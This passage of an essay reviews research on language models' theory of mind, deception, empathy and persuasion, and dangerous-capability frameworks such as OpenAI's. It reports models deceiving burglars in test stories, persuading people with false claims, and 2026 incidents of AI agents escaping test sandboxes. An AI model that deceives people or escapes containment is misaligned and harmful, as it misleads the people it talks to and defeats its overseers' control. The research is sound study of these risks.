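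In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic disputed the essay paragraph by paragraph. The critic argued that preparing might take many years, so waiting for the warning was like refusing to fund disease control until an outbreak had begun. Etzioni had compared planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty justifies belief in God however improbable he is. The critic replied that people insure their houses against fire, even though a house fire is much less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. Another participant noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score on puzzles like the trophy one from 63 to 71 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people.

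Etzioni's warning sign about conversation has plainly been met, and driverless taxis have at least partly met the one about cars. The other two are harder to judge because he set no score for them. *Artificial Canaries*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, later tried to provide a method, which Etzioni had not, for choosing such warning signs and testing whether they are useful.

A larger problem is that Etzioni chose his canaries as signs of human-level AI, which he expected to come later. An assistant that can hold a substantive conversation is already useful to a fraudster, so this canary gives no advance warning of fraud.

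Etzioni now puts more weight on controls. In October 2026 he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who is far more worried about AI. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was rogue AI or human error. But they agreed that companies will not regulate themselves adequately and that AI systems should get only the access they need, advice that makes sense whatever skills machines have.

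### LeCun: less capable than a cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument from missing skills most bluntly. In June 2023 he called the idea that AI posed an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). According to Business Insider, he told the Financial Times that October that language models could not plan or really reason, and that the debate was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. A year later, in an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*, he added persistent memory and a grasp of the physical world to the missing skills.

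A cat is a demanding standard for movement and for learning from little experience, but a poor one for danger, because language models can do harm with skills that cats lack, such as writing a convincing fake letter from a bank. LeCun may be right that language models lack something every mammal has, but they could still do much of what Bostrom listed.

By October 2026 LeCun had made an exception to his claim for mathematics and software development. Speaking in Seoul, he said AI was not smart enough to control humanity and, outside those fields, only replayed knowledge people had accumulated. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports his view that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. The exception for software matters because writing software is most of what a hacker does.

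LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the 2026 incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). Better sandboxes may well be the right remedy. But a leak matters only if the program inside can get through it, so this explanation relies on containment, while the earlier one relied on the machine's inability.

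### Lists of what to test for

Other researchers were more interested in what people might do with AI than in whether it would seize power. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in 2018, argued that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that normally takes human labour, intelligence and expertise. One example was the fraudulent message written for a particular victim, which Herley considered too laborious to use on a large scale. If software researched the victim and imitated a plausible sender, more people could attempt the fraud, perhaps without speaking the victim's language.

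In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues turned such worries into a list of nine capabilities that developers should test for. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims itself. This sets aside Pinker's argument about motive, because the tester assumes the motive and checks only for the skill.

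In December 2023 OpenAI adopted a Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release (OpenAI, 2023). It tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Persuasion had four levels. A model at the low level persuaded about as well as a poor article, and one at the medium level about as well as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A model at the high level matched someone able to sway a whole country, and one at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

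OpenAI could release a model if safeguards kept its risk at medium or below. But the framework described a medium level of persuasion as a significant aid to typical scams, comparable to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. OpenAI designed its limits to prevent catastrophes, and ordinary fraud fell below them. It later dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. Its models' risk levels for hacking have since risen. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out the critical level for one model.

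### The same skills on both lists

Many of these dangerous skills are also ones that economists had expected to keep work human.

| Skill | Safe-jobs literature | Bostrom, 2014 | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading people | Persuasion, negotiation, complex communication | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Persuasion |
| Reading people | Social perceptiveness | Part of social manipulation | Part of deception | Not separate |
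| Solving new problems | Originality, expert thinking | Technology research; improving itself | AI development; weapons acquisition | Autonomous AI research; novel weapons |
| Planning and managing | Managing people | Strategic planning | Long-horizon planning; political strategy | Part of autonomy |
| Programming | No bottleneck of its own, though some developers' jobs rated very safe | Hacking | Cyber-offence | Cybersecurity |
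| Copying itself to other computers | No | Part of hacking | Self-proliferation | Part of autonomy |
| Knowing that it is an AI under test | No | No | Situational awareness | No |
| Fine arts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Caring for others | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manual dexterity | Yes | No | No | No |

Scarcity is a simpler explanation for the overlap than contact between the writers, although Frey and Osborne did thank Bostrom for suggestions in their 2013 paper. Few people can negotiate brilliantly or break into a well-defended network, so employers pay them well. A criminal who wants their help has to outbid honest employers and trust the experts to keep quiet. A machine that supplies the skill cheaply threatens the experts' income and removes both obstacles for the criminal. OpenAI gave scarcity as a reason for its levels, calling strong persuasion "rare" and the execution of a cyberattack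 "a scarce skill that is generally learned from experience".

A rare skill is dangerous only if attackers need it and find it hard to get. Good painters are rare too, but a machine that paints well threatens painters more than it threatens the public.

Most would-be attackers can already do manual work themselves, so a dexterous machine gives them little they lacked. Adding robots is also expensive because somebody has to build each one, whereas a company can run a million copies of a persuasive program. And a system that can persuade or pay people can have them do physical tasks instead of using a robot.

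Laboratory work is an exception, because growing a dangerous pathogen takes manual skill that few people have. The framework's critical level for biological and similar weapons accounted for this by including a model that can complete the whole process without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

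## Social modelling: from missing faculty to measured skill

Economists expected the ability to read people to protect jobs, and safety researchers feared what a machine could do with it. Psychologists call the core of this ability theory of mind, which means working out what others believe, want and feel. They test it in children with a simple story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and while she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the box" has only reported where the marble is, while one who says "in the basket" has understood that Sally believes something false. Children usually learn this between the ages of four and six.

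The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who introduced this kind of test in 1983, linked it to lying. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that they saw that a deceiver has to use another person's false belief in his plan, which he can't do unless he knows that beliefs can be wrong. Caring for people seemed to require the same understanding, because it is hard to comfort a patient without grasping what she fears or has misunderstood. Language models struggled with such stories until about 2022. The natural conclusion, that they could neither deceive people nor look after them, rested on the assumption that a machine would have to do both the way people do.

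### Forty stories and a transparent bag

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski tested 11 language models on 40 new false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to complete a sentence about what Sam thinks is inside. Each task included the original story, three versions in which the character knows the truth (for example, because Sam has looked in the bag), and the same four stories with details such as popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model passed a task only if it correctly answered all 16 questions, two for each story. Guessing between two answers each time would succeed on about one task in 65,000.

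The small and older models solved none of the tasks. A model from January 2022 solved 5 percent, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent, and GPT-4 solved 75 percent in June 2023, about as many as six-year-old children do. Nobody had trained these models to solve the tasks. Kosinski suggested that they had picked up the skill from text in which characters believe different things.

In an early version of the study, a model from November 2022 solved 90 percent of the tasks. After Kosinski revised the stories and added controls in which the character knows the truth, the model's score fell to 20 percent, so it had apparently often assumed that the character was wrong. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent.

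Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had exposed the same weakness soon after Kosinski first posted his results. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made the popcorn bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98 percent when Sam could not read, and 87 percent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers rather than learned to multiply.

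Such failures matter less for judging danger, since a fraudster can make do with a program that gets only strange situations wrong.

The alterations tested common sense as well as theory of mind. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found that models often missed that someone who sees a transparent container also sees what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared once the researchers stated this explicitly. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave similar alterations to 757 people, who failed on half of them.

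Strachan and his team also gave models and people a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, hints and irony, but did badly at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it answered correctly every time. GPT-4 had drawn the right inference but had first answered too cautiously, so a tester who stopped at the first result would have wrongly concluded that it lacked the skill. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested nested beliefs of the form "I think that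 you believe that she knows", and found that GPT-4 reached adult level overall and did better than adults at six layers.

### From recognising a false belief to causing one

Language models that could understand false beliefs were soon able to create them. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten models with a story in which a burglar asks which room holds an expensive item. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98 percent of the time. In a second task, where it could put a misleading label on one of two boxes, it always did. GPT-2, from 2019, chose the deceptive option about half the time, as expected from guessing. Models that were better at recognising false beliefs also tended to be better at deceiving, though ten models are too few to establish much of a correlation.

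Hagendorff told the model in his stories that it wanted to protect the item, so he measured whether models can deceive, not whether they are inclined to. Most people with that aim would also mislead a burglar. A fraudster could use the same method to give a model an aim that calls for deception.

A model can recognise a belief without being able to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small models that anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, identified what a character knew or believed in 99.4 percent of cases but predicted what the character would then do in only 28.9 percent. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2 percent. Much of the failure was therefore easy to repair,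 and an attacker could add such a reminder as easily as a researcher.

### A bot that volunteers nothing

An observer can predict where Sally will look, but a persuader has to find out what someone believes and then change it. Researchers call this planning theory of mind, which means using a model of someone's beliefs to plan actions that will change them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game to measure this skill in people and in o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

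In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target starts out preferring a different proposal from the persuader's and would switch to the third if it learned everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others.

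In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and appeals to emotion or authority had no effect on it. In some games the persuader could see the bot's information and values, while in others it had to ask for them. The second experiment replaced the bot with people who played the same role with assigned values, and the third let people act on their own opinions.

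| Target | What the persuader could see | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Nothing about the target's mind | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | What it knew and wanted | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Nothing about the target's mind | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | What they knew and wanted | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | Nothing about the target's mind | 43% | 37% |
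| People with their own opinions | Their answers to a short survey | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the bot's state of mind for itself, it did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random, whose success rate the researchers put at about 10 percent. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed more facts, 5.3 per game compared with 2.5. Moore and colleagues concluded that it showed no sign of planning theory of mind.

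The same scattershot approach worked on people. In the games with assigned values and nothing visible, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions and still won half the time. The researchers calculated that only 2 percent of those conversations would have persuaded the bot. People often mentioned what they wanted without being asked, and if two proposals suited them equally well, they could go along with the persuader's choice, whereas the bot kept to its first preference.

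Judged by their assigned values, these people almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19 percent of games they chose better, so they were not simply gullible. Because persuasion in this experiment was often good for both sides, the results are weak evidence of how easily o3 could talk people into something that harms them.

o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the games that revealed the target's state of mind. Its smaller leads in the other games could be due to chance. The 94 percent figure comes from just 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in the third experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey. Even so, o3 was at least roughly as persuasive as ordinary people when it talked to people, although it did no better than chance when it had to discover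 the bot's state of mind. Much larger trials also suggest that models are at least roughly as persuasive as people.

Moore and colleagues suspect that o3 relies on learned associations and lacks a model of how beliefs cause actions. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had already urged researchers to test for associative learning, as zoologists do before crediting an animal with insight. But o3 might also have failed because it planned poorly over several steps, or because the bot was a very unhelpful partner.

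Newer models have done better in other interactive tests. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people in two games against computer opponents. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer tries to anticipate that choice when deciding whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The other was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents at three levels of sophistication. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse while GPT-5 did better, and GPT-5 beat the human average at every level. Although these opponents were easier to figure out than a stranger in conversation, because they followed programmed rules and the players saw the result of every round, people who were reassured by o3's failure should have expected it to be temporary.

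### Arranging what others see

People can also plant a belief without saying anything, by controlling what someone sees. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing the Sally and Anne story. The model ran the scene instead of watching it, moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms until they held the beliefs it had been told to produce. To make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock was in the cupboard, for example, it could let her watch the clock go in, send her out and then remove the clock. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava thinks the clock is in the cupboard, or required up to three such results at once.

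The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks set in a hotel, a hospital, a government building, a military base and a wedding reception. They also gave 15 tasks each to 40 people recruited online, all of whom had passed two easy practice tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human group. The models differed widely on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

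| Model | False-belief tasks completed, out of 440 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 350 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 160 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0% |

The human participants scored between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their results did not differ significantly from Sonnet's. They were also more consistent than the capable models, whose success depended more on the story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital.

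Every model, like the human group, was better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of its odds on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal because it suggests that models may be better at honest work than at deception. That seems too hopeful, because creating a false belief requires hiding something as well as showing something, which is harder for anyone, whatever their intentions. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, which poses the greatest risk because it is the most capable model.

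The team also turned each task into a quiz about a finished story, which is how most earlier studies had measured theory of mind. GPT-5 failed the quiz version of 102 false-belief tasks but completed 74 of those tasks when it could act, so testing it only with questions would have underestimated its ability. The same method would have overestimated the small models that Saxena and colleagues tested, which could answer the questions but not use the answers.

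Slater's characters went wherever the model sent them and had no suspicions or plans of their own. Real people are less compliant, so success here does not show that GPT-5 could direct people in a real office.

### The harm did not need the human skill

A bank would have been wrong to write in its 2025 threat model that language models could not manipulate its customers because they lacked a human-like theory of mind. The claim that models lacked this skill would have been defensible, and Moore's experiment with the bot would have supported it, but o3 persuaded people without it. The bank should have tested on customers whether a model could get them to change a decision, by whatever means.

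The machine's lack of this skill does protect a target who behaves much like the bot, such as a clerk who volunteers nothing, ignores charm and urgency, and approves a transfer only if it meets written conditions. But this protection comes from the clerk's procedure as much as from the machine's weakness, and it shrinks if the attacker already knows what the clerk knows and wants. Giving o3 that information about the bot raised its success rate from 6 to 65 percent. Attackers can buy or steal such information, or have a model infer it. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, describes research in which models inferred an author's age, education and social class from ordinary text, and warns that they may come to infer beliefs and preferences in the same way.

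### Empathy without a carer

People also confused empathy, as a human faculty, with its effects. Frey and Osborne counted caring for others among the skills that would protect jobs from automation, and the lists of dangerous capabilities from Bostrom, DeepMind and OpenAI left empathy out. It seemed that machines would not have this skill, and that it would do no harm if they did.

Whether machines can feel empathy is disputed, but they can write answers that people rate as empathetic. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues published a comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of answers to 195 medical questions from an internet forum. Health professionals who did not know who had written each answer rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against under 5 percent of the doctors'. The study showed that warm writing was no longer scarce, but it did not test bedside manner,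 since the doctors were volunteers typing short replies in their spare time.

Companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell that warmth in the form of artificial friends and partners who are always available. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Nguyen warns that a developer could use a model's skill at reading people to encourage emotional attachment. Developers have a financial reason to do this because attached users stay longer and pay more.

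Some users benefit. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found in experiments published in 2025 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The same year, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Over four weeks, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among those who used it, much more than in the waiting-list group. Staff reviewed the conversations and could step in, oversight that commercial companions rarely offer.

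The evidence on heavy use is more worrying but harder to interpret. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the style of chatbot at random but not the time people spent with it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

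In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so each share amounts to about 1.2 million people. Many people turn to ChatGPT because they are already in trouble, so these numbers don't show that it caused the distress. OpenAI nevertheless added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models, after leaving it out of its first framework for dangerous capabilities two years earlier.

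An AI companion can cause harm even when nobody wants it to. It may be enough that a company wants long conversations and a user wants comfort. Estimates of the risk from attacks usually start with the number of people who want to cause harm, so they don't fit this case.

Courts and legislatures responded after families blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide in 2024 sued Character.AI, which later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided what part the chatbot had played. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law in force since January 2026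 adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by violations sue.

In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork. The law protects therapists' work whether or not a machine could do it well, but it does not stop people from telling their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot.

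## Persuasion: from human advantage to machine advantage

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a computer program, debated Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, in San Francisco. The program argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and each side had 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debate 79 percent of the audience agreed with the program's position, and afterwards only 62 percent did, so Natarajan won. But 58 percent of the audience said the program had taught them more, while 20 percent said Natarajan had.

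The result matched most people's expectations. A machine could collect facts, but persuasion seemed to also need warmth, timing or a feel for the audience. Seven years later, language models were more persuasive than champion debaters in text, mainly because they used facts or statements that sounded factual.

### A quiz with an unreliable adviser

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's persuasiveness with that of people. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted by text with an adviser, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human advisers earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew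 that the adviser might be an AI and might not be helpful.

| Adviser | Correct answers after honest advice | Correct answers after deceptive advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so people did little better than chance when Claude misled them.

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and this lead fell by about a point with each further question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice 61 percent of the time instead of 73. People who caught a human adviser doing the same did not become more wary. Because Claude's advantage shrinks with repeated use, people have some protection against a chatbot they use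 every day, but little against a fraudster who needs to persuade them only once.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no better than people overall, though it was better at deceiving. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) cites an analysis that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people, with large differences between models and topics.

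### Facts, true or false

Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, many people have feared messages tailored to each voter's personality. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether tailoring and several other changes make some models more persuasive than others. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how many points each change added to the average shift in opinion.

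| Change to the model | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, compared with just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Having a second program pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Giving it or training it on personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

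Personal information helped least. Two methods that human campaigners value, appealing to listeners' moral values and drawing out listeners' own experiences, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

The second program in the table was trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. It raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The maker of a leading model can refuse to let it write propaganda, but has no control over a small model on someone else's computer.

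The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Perhaps a model instructed to keep producing evidence continues after it has run out of good evidence.

### Against champions and canvassers

These experiments had compared models mostly with each other. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with some of the most skilled human persuaders they could hire. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with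 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, and £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 entrants, competing for up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics and had about 8 paid hours to research them | 8.3 | 4.6 |
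| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, with a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 such conversations at work. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points and led on all ten topics. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

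Because a group's average can hide an exceptional individual, the researchers also estimated how much each of 275 people in the first two experiments moved opinions. The most persuasive, a debater, moved them by 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The team hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more. A gift of up to £1 from a windfall is a small request, so the threefold advantage may not hold for larger sums.

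Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to help the humans catch up by giving 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

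### Thirty-seven claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write messages averaging 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace and cut its messages to about their length. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims could account for 89 percent of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

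Averages for 13 groups correlate much more strongly than individual conversations would, and a correlation cannot show that the claims themselves changed people's minds. The slowed AI is better evidence because the researchers deliberately changed its speed and length, but this test can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of everything else that changes when messages get shorter and slower. The rules also held the human persuaders back a little, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a campaign worker with a file of ready answers could.

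The data also do not show why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular listener cares about, or people might take quantity as a sign of a strong case. The second possibility would help explain how a model can persuade people without working out what they believe, since a persuader who makes 37 claims has less need to know which one will work.

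Liu and colleagues had also suggested that Claude was more persuasive because it sounded more certain than people and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". The later experiments did not support this explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

False claims worked about as well as true ones. Counting only the accurate claims predicted the effect less well than counting all of them, with an R² of 0.75. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Someone who wants to mislead people therefore loses little by using a model that invents evidence, at least until somebody checks it.

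### Seven pence a conversation

The same experiments show roughly how cheap persuasion has become. The donation conversations typically lasted 10 minutes and had five exchanges. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6 was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written. A token is about three-quarters of a word.

- canvasser: £140 × 10/60 = £23.33
- model, writing: 5 replies × 294 words ≈ 2,000 tokens ≈ 5 cents
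- model, reading: about 9,500 tokens ≈ 5 cents

The reading figure assumes 1,000 tokens of instructions and short messages from the listener, which the model rereads before each reply. The total is about 10 cents, or between 7 and 8 pence, so a conversation with a canvasser earning £140 an hour costs as much as about 300 with the model. Few canvassers earn that much. At the £12 an hour that the researchers paid ordinary people, a human conversation costs £2, which is still more than 25 times as much as one with the model.

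An organisation that persuades strangers by text now has little financial reason to hire people to do it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 American midterm campaign even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". Jobs that involve speaking are harder to judge because Hackenburg's team tested neither voice nor face-to-face conversation. All their persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A canvasser on a doorstep or a salesperson with clients they have known for ten years may still do better than a machine.

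The researchers also paid the listeners about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of a listener's time cost far more than running the model. Outside an experiment, a campaign usually has to get people to listen without paying them.

### Getting people to listen

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of reaching voters. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) reports these figures in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The chatbot's 300-fold advantage in the cost of talking therefore shrinks to about twofold at most in the cost of persuading a voter. Models have improved since. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political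 Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A more persuasive model lowers the cost per persuaded voter, but only among people who have agreed to talk to it.

Simon considers persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" and attention the hard one. Results from texting campaigns support him. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed for an hour or more. At those rates, a million texts would produce between 1,700 and 3,400 conversations of that length. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political gave a higher reply rate of 5 to 10 percent, but he also said that 2.5 million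 texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about 1 percent.

Another way to get attention is to use a chatbot that people already talk to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which some of the 3,160 participants were given a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever they brought up the subject. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, and most people do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The experiment is good evidence about that kind of persuasion, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that brings up the subject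 itself, or about subjects people often ask about, such as what to buy.

A generous estimate for the texting campaign assumes that every long conversation had the 21-point effect. A million texts would then change between about 360 and 710 answers. That many votes could decide a very close election, but a campaign could hardly count on getting them, since changing a vote is harder than changing an answer about policy.

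Most of the change in opinion also fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team asked participants from the first three experiments for their views again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect had remained after one month. A conversation with an AI can therefore affect opinions for months, which is unusual for political persuasion, but a campaign that wants the full effect needs to talk to people shortly before they vote, or repeatedly. Nobody has yet shown whether repetition would preserve the effect.

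### The dispute over real-world effects

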